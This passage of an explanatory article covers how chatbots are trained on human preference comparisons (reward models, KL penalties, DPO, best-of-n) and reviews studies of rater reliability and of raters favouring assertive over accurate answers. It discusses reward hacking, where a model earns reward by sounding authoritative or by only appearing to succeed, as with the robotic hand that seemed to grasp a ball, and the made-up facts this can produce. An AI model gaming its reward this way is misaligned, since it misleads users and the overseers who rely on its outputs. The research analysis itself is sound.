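# Reward hacking and hallucination in chatbots trained on models of human preference

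## How chatbots are trained on human comparisons

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that writes text one fragment of a word at a time, which its developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of that further training relies on people reading two or more answers to the same request and picking the one they prefer. The developers train a second model on those choices to score any answer, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

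Critics of RLHF argue that people are unreliable judges, so a chatbot rewarded for pleasing them will learn to sound authoritative whether or not it is right, and will make up facts. They add that the problem is worse because a model of people's preferences does the scoring. Stanford's natural language processing course, CS224N, teaches a version of this criticism. How much of it holds depends on the details of the training.

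### From predicting text to ranking answers

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its parameters to predict each next fragment of a very large body of text. The resulting model can reproduce a great deal of knowledge, but it has no particular tendency to help anyone. Its training objective also does not distinguish harmless slips from falsehoods. Mu (2023) illustrates this in *Lecture 10* of the Stanford course with the sentence "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". A model that predicts "adventure" instead of "fantasy" receives the same penalty as one that predicts "musical" with equal confidence, although Avatar is an adventure show and not a musical.

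The next step is to show the model what good answers look like. The standard account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, collected demonstrations of good answers for some 13,000 prompts (requests to the model), and fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model that chooses the words is called the *policy*. The model fine-tuned on these demonstrations is the *reference policy*, the starting point from which developers measure all later change.

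Demonstrations are expensive, and it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so the contractors also acted as raters (papers often call them labelers or annotators). For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine answers from the model. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. To save money, the team had a single contractor judge most comparisons.

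People who judge chatbot answers are asked to rank them rather than score them because scores are harder to assign reliably. In *Lecture 7*, the 2026 version of the Stanford lecture, Yang shows a summary of a news report on a magnitude 4.2 earthquake. The summary claims "massive damage", and Yang asks whether it deserves a 4.1, a 6.6 or a 3.2. Choosing between two summaries requires no scale, and Yang cites research that found such choices more reliable than ratings. However, a comparison doesn't show how good either answer is in absolute terms. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the preferred answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Even when both answers are wrong, one is still recorded as the winner.

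### Fitting the reward model

Developers make the *reward model* from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even to train a policy with 175 billion.

The comparisons contain choices and no scores, so the developers need a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

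P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If A scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. This rises to about 88% for a gap of 2 points and about 95% for a gap of 3.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made come out as probable as possible. For a single comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

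loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the same curve that turned a gap into a probability above. In words, the loss is small when the answer that the rater chose has the higher score, and it grows the more firmly the scores contradict the rater. If the chosen answer is one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it is one point behind, the loss is 1.31.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by hand so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average. A reward of 2 therefore means that raters would probably pick this answer over one that scores 0, about 88% of the time, not that the answer is good, let alone true. The score also doesn't show why raters disagree. A 73% split could arise because every rater wavers, or because 73% firmly prefer one answer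 and the rest firmly prefer the other. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls Bradley-Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems about right.

### Optimising the policy against it

The last step requires no raters. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy and generates answers to a fresh set of prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT. The reward model scores each answer. An algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers and fitting a new reward model, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations.

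If the score were the whole reward, the policy could drift towards any text on which the reward model happened to give high marks, including text unlike anything the raters had judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, wrote the full reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( policy(y|x) / reference(y|x) )

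Here policy(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference policy to give a certain answer, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points.

The average of that logarithm, over the answers the policy writes, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Researchers use it to measure how far training has moved the model, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and the trained policy always gives the same one of them, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Stiennon and colleagues penalised it to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep the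 policy's answers similar to those on which they had trained the reward model.

It is possible to write down the policy that would maximise this penalised reward exactly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as

ideal(y|x) = reference(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is short. With some rearranging, the average penalised reward of any policy turns out to equal β log Z(x), minus β times the KL divergence between that policy and the ideal one. Nothing the policy does can change β log Z(x), and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best a policy can do is to match the ideal.

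The formula reweights answers by multiplying each one's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, which makes the outcome very sensitive to β. In an invented example, the reference policy answers an obscure question with "I'm not sure" nine times for every confident guess, and the reward model scores the guess one point higher. With β at 1, the odds in favour of "I'm not sure" drop from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, and the policy guesses some 2,400 times for every "I'm not sure", or more than 99.9% of the time. A one-point gap means that raters preferred the guess 73% of the time. Real training only approximates this result, but the example shows how a moderate preference among raters can lead a chatbot to give the preferred answer almost every time.

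Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to avoid training a separate reward model, in a method called direct preference optimisation. They solved the formula for the reward and substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, where Z(x) cancels because both answers share a prompt. The resulting loss fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Yang reports that almost all openly released language models now use this method. It still fits a model of preferences, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge in their subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

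A cruder way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. Developers draw n answers from the reference policy, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. Raising n puts more optimization pressure on the reward model, which makes the method useful for experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute its KL divergence from the reference policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, for instance, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats for any n. The formula is close when each possible answer is so improbable that the n draws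 rarely repeat, which should hold for all but very short answers. Beirami and colleagues also proved that, judged by the same reward, the selected answer beats a single draw from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4.

### Where truth comes in

The reward R(x, y) combines a predicted preference with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and has no term for truth. Accuracy can raise an answer's score only to the extent that raters noticed it and were influenced by it, and that the reward model learned the pattern from their choices. The penalty preserves some of the reference policy's accuracy, but it preserves that policy's errors in the same way.

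Developers can ask raters to consider whether an answer is truthful, as Ouyang and colleagues did. But when the criteria conflicted, the team prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training data. A rater could therefore notice an error and still follow the instructions by choosing the answer that contained it. In the final evaluations, the team instead asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The team was open about this difference and left the harder design decisions to later work.

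For some tasks, developers can reward correctness directly instead of relying on raters' opinions. In mathematics, Lambert notes, they can label a correct solution as the preferred answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. But much of what people ask for has no correct answer to check against. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in the InstructGPT comparison data. Developers also use other AI models as raters. The balance of human and AI judgements used to train the newest chatbots is not public, according to Lambert, so outsiders cannot tell how much any of them depended on human raters.

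### The argument and its two gaps

Yang sets out the case against this kind of training as a handful of short claims:

1. Human preferences are unreliable.
2. Reward hacking, which means gaining reward by a route that does not deliver what the reward was meant to measure, is a common problem in reinforcement learning.
3. Chatbots earn reward for responses that seem authoritative and helpful, regardless of truth.
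4. This can result in made-up facts and hallucinations, that is, fluent statements presented as fact that are false or unsupported.
5. Models of human preferences are even more unreliable.

Yang puts news reports of errors by Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing beside claim 4, and a graph from Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiments beside claim 5.

The slides don't state how the claims are connected. The natural reading is that raters cannot reliably tell a true answer from a convincing one, so convincing answers earn the reward, and optimisation pushes the chatbot towards the easiest way to be convincing, which is sometimes to make things up. Claim 5 is separate. The other four claims would still hold if the reward model were perfect, and a poor reward model could cause trouble even if the raters never made a mistake.

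Claim 4 uses the word "can", so one well-documented case would be enough to establish it. Listeners may well come away with the much bigger claim that RLHF is a main reason why chatbots hallucinate. Mu was more guarded in the 2023 lecture, telling students that made-up facts "might be because of RLHF".

Gao and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of unreliability. The first is a gap between what raters choose and what is true or, more broadly, what people want. As an example, they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to appear to grasp a ball. The second is a gap between raters' choices and the reward model's scores. Stiennon and colleagues attribute this gap to the reward model's limited capacity and to the small number of comparisons it was trained on, all drawn from a fairly narrow range of answers.

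The earthquake summary can illustrate both kinds of failure. A rater who skims the article may prefer the version with "massive damage" because it sounds more informative, while another may notice the exaggeration and still like that version better. In either case, the failure is between truth and rater. If careful raters mark the summary down but the reward model still gives it a high score, the failure is between rater and reward model.

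Errors by raters and errors by the reward model also need different remedies. More comparisons and a larger reward model should make its predictions of raters' preferences more accurate, but a better reward model will also reproduce raters' mistakes more faithfully. To reduce those mistakes, developers need raters with more time or expertise, or instructions that weigh accuracy differently. When a trained chatbot invents a fact, readers can't tell from the answer which kind of error led to it. To find out, someone has to show the answer to raters like those who supplied the comparisons and see whether they prefer it as strongly as the reward model predicts.

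## How reliable human judgements of text are

Human preferences can be unreliable in several senses. A rater may compare the same two answers on different days and choose differently for no particular reason. Two raters may disagree because one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one, and neither is wrong. Or a whole panel may prefer an answer that contains a false statement because nobody noticed it.

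The argument against RLHF rests mostly on errors that raters miss. Random inconsistency adds noise to the training data without favouring false answers over true ones, and differences in taste leave open what a chatbot should do. The usual measure of reliability is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. It falls when people are inconsistent or their tastes differ, but it can't reveal an error that both people missed, because they still agree.

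### Agreement between people

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the study was designed. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, so two people choosing at random would agree half the time. On pairs written by a model that had only learned to imitate human summaries, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across all the training data, raters agreed with one another 72% of the time.

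Raters agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the gap is within the margin of error. The result is also less surprising because the researchers had trained the raters to judge as they did, kept those who learned to, and dismissed the weakest.

Researchers agreed less often on harder pairs. They agreed about 65% of the time on two summaries from the same RLHF-trained policy, but about 80% of the time when one summary came from a weaker model and the other from a person. The lower figure is more worrying for RLHF, because late in training the reward model has to rank answers from such a policy. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have revealed details that some of them had overlooked, or the less stubborn researcher may have given in.

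An earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), used a harder task. Hired raters picked the best of four texts, so guessing would produce agreement only 25% of the time. The authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the raters less often, though the paper gives two sets of figures for this. The main text gives 46% for summaries and 38% for "sentiment", a task of choosing the happiest continuation of a story. The appendix gives those two numbers as the raters' agreement with one another, and puts agreement between authors and raters at 38% for summaries and 44% for sentiment.

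The table roughly compares agreement on two-way and four-way choices by showing what fraction of the distance from guessing to full agreement people covered. The 2019 figures come from the appendix. The table also includes InstructGPT, whose developers reported separate rates for the contractors who produced the training data and for a second group who produced none of it and took no screening test.

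| Task | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Guessing | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two summaries (2020) | Raters with researchers | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| | Raters with each other | 72% | 50% | 44% |
| Best of four summaries (2019) | Authors with each other | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| | Raters with each other | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| | Authors with raters | 38% | 25% | 17% |
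| Answers to general requests (InstructGPT, 2022) | Training raters with each other | 73% | 50% | 45% |
| | Separate raters with each other | 77% | 50% | 55% |

By this measure, the researchers agreed with one another about as much in 2019 as in 2020, but the raters agreed with the researchers much more in 2020. Closer supervision probably explains much of that increase. In 2019, some raters seem to have relied on shortcuts, such as checking whether a summary had copied its sentences from the post.

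People with good judgement may still disagree when two texts are equally good. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) re-examined the 2020 data and found one pair of summaries, about a road trip across the United States, on which 22 judgements split 11 to 11. Those summaries may be equally good. On another pair, about a woman dating a married man, all 22 judgements favoured the same summary. They also trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons. The most accurate model was trained on a mixture of contested and clear pairs, and the least accurate on the set with the least agreement.

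The overall agreement rate does not show how much agreement varies from one pair of texts to another. Two raters would agree 72% of the time if every pair split raters 83 to 17, but also if raters were unanimous on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the rest.

### Whether people repeat their own choices

When one person answers the same question twice, differences between people can't explain a change in the answer. RLHF projects seldom repeat questions this way, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test. Participants compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The model had access to stored information about the participant for one reply but not the other. After three days, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 pairs (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they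 had first called a reply "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

With so few cases, the true overall rate could plausibly be between 57% and 78%. The scale also allowed "about the same", so a changed answer was not always a reversal. Still, these people were judging replies to their own questions, so they were best placed to know what they wanted. If raters generally repeat their own judgements only about 70% of the time, that inconsistency alone could explain a 72% agreement rate between different people.

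Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public collections of ratings for cases where one person had rated the same text, or text with the same meaning, more than once. Both collections use scores from 0 to 100, which are harder to give consistently than comparisons. In one, a participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user types "Hello" and the chatbot offers help. In the other, participants scored how harmful requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. When a participant scored two requests that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

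Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. In 25 of them, including the greeting, they saw nothing for the person to have a preference about. In 14, the person seemed to have formed a judgement on the spot from whatever came to mind. For instance, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real opinion that had not settled. The sorting involves a good deal of interpretation, and the proportions cannot be generalised to all ratings because the researchers started from inconsistent cases. They accept that people probably have stable preferences between answers of clearly different quality.

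They also argue that the inconsistency is not random. The more consistent half of the participants rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and excluding the least consistent participants changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The link between consistency and higher ratings may be partly arithmetical, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer who drops inconsistent raters to reduce noise may also change what the chatbot learns to refuse.

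People can even fail to notice when an answer they chose moments earlier is swapped for the one they rejected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer, labelled as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One had chosen a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". Shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

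Wu's result suggests that developers can't check a choice by asking people for their reasons, since people readily give reasons for a choice they didn't make. It does not show that the choices recorded in a real RLHF project are wrong, because nobody swaps the answers there and the recorded choice would be the original one.

### What voting can repair

Developers can correct for inconsistency by asking more people, but inconsistency is not the only problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that this remedy assumes each choice is a noisy sample of one stable preference, so enough choices will average out to it. The assumption fails if something moves many raters in the same direction, and preference datasets rarely record a rater's condition or what the rater had been reading.

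A small calculation shows how much voting should help. Suppose that a rater makes the right choice with probability p, and that three raters err independently. Their majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each rater agrees with the researchers 72% of the time and the raters err independently, a majority of three should agree with them 81% of the time (37% when all three do, plus 44% when exactly two do). With nine raters, it would be 92%. Stiennon and colleagues tried a majority vote of three raters on the part of their data that had enough repeated judgements. Agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, about half the expected gain.

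One explanation is that raters make the same mistakes. If the researchers were always right and each rater independently matched them 72% of the time, two raters would agree only 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). Raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, so they must have disagreed with the researchers on the same pairs far more often than chance would produce. The same features of a summary may have misled them, or they may all have found the same pairs difficult.

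The other explanation is that the researchers were often wrong. They agreed with each other only 73% of the time, as two independent judges would if each were right 84% of the time. A rater who matches such a judge 72% of the time must be right about 82% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters would be right 92% of the time but would match the researcher only 78% of the time, because the researcher is sometimes wrong. Under the same assumptions, two raters would agree 71% of the time, close to the observed 72%.

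Noise in the researchers' choices could therefore explain nearly all of the shortfall, although the rates come from different parts of the data and the match may be partly luck. The calculation also assumes that researchers and raters don't make the same errors. If everyone on the project tended to overlook the same kind of mistake, every agreement rate would go up.

People's reliability is easier to measure when they check facts, because their verdicts can be compared with an answer key. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 475 people research whether sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot were accurate. They compared the verdicts with an answer key that more careful raters had prepared for 1,918 sentences. Individuals matched the key 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 people per sentence, matched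 it 80.6% of the time. If people's errors were independent, a majority vote of five should have matched it about 90% of the time.

That gap is more likely to come from many people misjudging the same sentences than from errors in the answer key. The team's best combination of human and AI verdicts matched the key 91.3% of the time, so the key was wrong on at most about 9% of sentences, unless the combination happened to repeat the key's mistakes. Even with that many mistakes, five independent raters should have matched the key about 87% of the time.

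When raters share a bias, adding more of them makes the outcome worse. Combining their votes removes random errors but leaves the bias, which then looks like a consensus. Suppose an invented statistic makes an answer look well researched, and seven in ten raters prefer that answer to an honest one without a statistic. A single rater picks the answer with the invented statistic 70% of the time, a majority vote of three raters picks it 78% of the time, and a majority vote of nine picks it 90% of the time.

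Ziegler and colleagues already doubted in 2019 that averaging raters' judgements would be enough. When every summary has some defect, raters must decide which defect is worst, and honest people will disagree. Ziegler's team suggested asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary instead, because two people who disagree about which problem is most important may still agree that both problems exist.

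### Errors that raters miss

Asking people to list errors only helps if they can find them. Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested this in *Beyond Majority Vote*, using 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers first went through each answer section by section. OpenAI's GPT-5 also looked for errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers then ruled mainly on the sections where the first readers had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5.

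An individual first reader caught only 21% of the errors that the medical experts confirmed and 20% of those that the fact-checkers confirmed. When a first reader reported an error, the experts upheld it 87% of the time and the fact-checkers 75% of the time, so first readers failed mostly by missing errors. GPT-5 caught 71% of the errors that the experts confirmed and 80% of those that the fact-checkers confirmed, but the experts and fact-checkers examined sections chosen partly on the basis of GPT-5's own reports, which inflates these figures.

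The 20% figure probably makes the readers look worse than they were. The experts and fact-checkers sometimes counted missing information and faulty citations, which the readers' instructions had largely left out. They also saw comments from the readers and GPT-5 before giving a final ruling, and persuasive comments may have swayed them. Two medical experts reached the same verdict 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers did so 67% of the time.

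For RLHF, the readers' overall grades may matter more than their section-by-section marks, because a rater comparing two answers also judges each as a whole. Cecil and Freedman found that most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible average grade had an error in at least one section.

Human annotators can miss errors. Cecil and Freedman had medical experts re-examine sections from MedExpert, a collection of medical answers, in which GPT-5 had reported an error and the original annotators had not. The experts upheld 78% of those reports, though some were minor or fell outside what the annotators were looking for. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that existing human annotations also missed claims that a source text did not support. People also report errors that aren't there. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers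 rechecked 108 errors crowdworkers had marked in machine-written text and judged only 45.3% of the marks fully correct, even though the workers had passed a qualification test.

People still miss errors when they have more time and experience. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, asked contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers to review computer code in which other contractors had planted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each task, whereas the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind checked about 25 sentences an hour. The reviewers still caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques.

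McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The contractors who planted the bugs checked them against an AI critic to make sure they were subtle, so reviewers would probably do better on a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

### Rating with an AI assistant

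If models find errors that people miss, raters might do better with a model's help. McAleese and colleagues gave some contractors a draft critique from CriticGPT, which they could edit, cut or add to. These contractors wrote more complete critiques than those working alone, but also reported more problems that were trivial or non-existent. CriticGPT by itself reported the most such problems.

The team then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered its rating in 24% of these cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

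The difference reflects more than the benefit of assistance, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those were probably worse to begin with. A critique can also persuade a rater of a fault that isn't there. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether assisted ratings lead to a better chatbot, and they warn that critics might remove some human biases while introducing new ones. If every assisted rater picked up the same new bias from a critic, adding more votes would not remove it.

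How an AI assistant presents its findings affects how accurately people judge text. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help on sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. On the 280 hardest sentences, unaided people were right about 69% of the time and the AI about 60%. Showing people only the search results and quotations the AI had gathered raised their accuracy to 73%. This improved accuracy when the AI's own verdict was right and did not measurably reduce it when the verdict was wrong.

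Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but made them worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Across all 280 sentences, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Participants had seen explicit warnings that the AI could be mistaken.

By a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and unaided individuals matched the answer key on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations and search results no longer measurably improved raters' accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered it. The rise in unaided accuracy suggests that at least some missed errors come from inexperience and that developers can reduce them by giving raters practice.

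### Disagreement as a difference in values

Some researchers object to treating disagreement between raters as unreliability. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that disagreement often reflects differences in human values, which are lost when developers discard it as error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) extends this objection to reward models, arguing that fitting a single score to everyone's pooled judgements favours one answer even when several are acceptable.

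For many requests, raters can surely disagree without any of them being wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could make the same choice every time, so a repeat test would not reveal a problem. A majority vote would then overrule raters who had made no mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal when it comes from personal beliefs.

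The objection does not apply to false statements that raters fail to notice. For example, one of the errors that medical experts confirmed in MedExpert concerned how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy. An annotator who missed that error was not expressing a value. A panel with more varied backgrounds would help only if it included someone who knew the claim was false.

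Even after a rater has seen an error, deciding how much it counts is a value judgement. As with InstructGPT, the developers' instructions partly settle this. The instructions for the 2020 summarisation project listed accuracy third, after capturing the essence of the post and clarity, and generally gave more weight to criteria higher on the list.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* acknowledges that it is hard in practice to tell raters' errors from differences in their values. If a rater prefers an answer that contains a false statement, one test is to point out the statement and ask the rater to choose again. Raters who change their minds had probably overlooked it. Those who stand by their choice either doubt the correction or care more about something else in the answer.

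## What raters reward besides accuracy

When raters miss an error, they choose between answers for other reasons. Researchers have tested whether people favour answers that are assertive, complex, long or neatly formatted, or that agree with the user, and whether they give lower ratings to answers containing hedges such as "I think" or "perhaps".

If raters prefer confident answers, they may simply enjoy the tone. Or they may care about accuracy but have no way to check it, so they take confidence as a sign that the writer knows the subject. These raters would stop preferring a confident answer if they learned it was false, whereas raters who enjoy the tone might still prefer it. Confident answers may also be better in ways that raters notice, in which case the preference is not a mistake. Researchers have to vary the tone themselves and check the facts independently to tell these explanations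 apart.

### Assertiveness and complexity

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is the most direct test of what raters reward. It first measured how much different errors affect people's ratings. Crowdworkers checked 900 responses, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

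In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues deliberately varied the style of the responses. They gave five chatbots a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or assertively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic". Other versions asked for short, simple words or long, technical ones. Crowdworkers then checked the responses for factual errors, under guidelines that told them to use Wikipedia or Google. The instructions might also change how many errors the chatbots made, so the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table gives the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

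| Style requested | Crowdworkers found an error | Authors found an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors about three times as often in cautious responses as in assertive ones, but the researchers found errors twice as often in the assertive responses. The crowdworkers' error rates differed from the researchers' by 5 percentage points for cautious responses and 22 for assertive ones.

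The authors' sample has only about 60 responses per style, so cautious and assertive responses may differ less in accuracy than these figures suggest. The crowdworkers judged about 300 per style, so the fall in the errors they reported is less likely to be due to chance. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Tone swayed the crowdworkers even though they were asked whether a response was false, not whether they liked it. This suggests that they took assertiveness as evidence of accuracy, or at least as a reason not to look anything up. However, some may have called cautious responses inaccurate because they disliked them. A similar effect may have appeared in the first experiment, where Hosking and colleagues slipped in responses that the same chatbot had written to a different request. These responses were off topic but no more likely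 to be false, yet crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them. They did not report more repetition or formatting errors. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a poor first impression affected the crowdworkers' judgement of the facts.

Complex language had no comparable effect on the errors that crowdworkers reported. Crowdworkers and the authors both found slightly fewer errors in complex responses than in simple ones. If the crowdworkers were treating complexity as a sign of accuracy, they had some basis for doing so in this sample.

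Quality ratings rose with both assertiveness and complexity, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.53, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These figures can't show whether people think a response is good because it is assertive or find it assertive because they think it is good. The hidden instructions help distinguish these explanations because the researchers chose the style. Asking for assertiveness raised quality ratings slightly, and asking for caution produced the lowest-rated responses.

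Some of those low ratings were probably fair. When the researchers asked how to make sloe gin, one chatbot given the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A user who wanted sloe gin has good reason to prefer a recipe for it.

Hosking and colleagues also compared chatbots with the same rated quality. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Because the two models differ in many other ways, Hosking and colleagues treat this only as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than it raises quality. The comparison does show that a chatbot can earn good ratings with a more modest tone.

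### Hedged answers

Records of raters' choices also suggest that raters dislike doubt more than they like certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public collections of comparisons for hedges and for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain". Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of chosen answers and 2.95% of rejected ones, although the researchers had expected them to be more common in chosen answers. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, hedged answers won 8% less often than answers that professed certainty and 9% less often than plain statements, which contain neither.

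The differences are small, and people may not have made all the choices in the four collections, since at least one is synthetic, as its title states. Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether the hedged answers were correct, so raters may have marked them down for being wrong or vague.

The same researchers found some reason to suspect this when they gave multiple-choice questions to nine chatbots from 2023, mostly with instructions to indicate how certain they were. Confident answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Someone choosing between a confident answer and a hedged one without checking either would do better to pick the confident one. But those percentages combine easy and hard questions. A rater compares two answers to the same question, often from the same model, so a difference in tone may be a much weaker sign of which is right.

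Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond to expressions of certainty and doubt in a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. In the first version, 25 participants saw only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers that opened with an expression of certainty and nearly 90% of plain statements, but looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. A chatbot therefore doesn't need to say it is certain for people to trust it, as long as it doesn't express doubt.

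These participants had only tone to judge by, and they treated it as evidence. In later versions of the game, participants saw the whole answer, learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had decided well, and gained a point for relying on a correct answer or lost one for relying on a wrong one. When the system's tone matched its accuracy, they made the right decision 97% of the time.

Another group played with a system that expressed certainty about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though the system's confidence was reliable by then. For a third group, the system instead hedged on five correct answers. Their average fell further at first, to 66%, but then recovered to 98%. False confidence hurt performance for longer than needless hedging did, even though participants got accurate feedback after every round,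 which raters seldom do.

### Length and formatting

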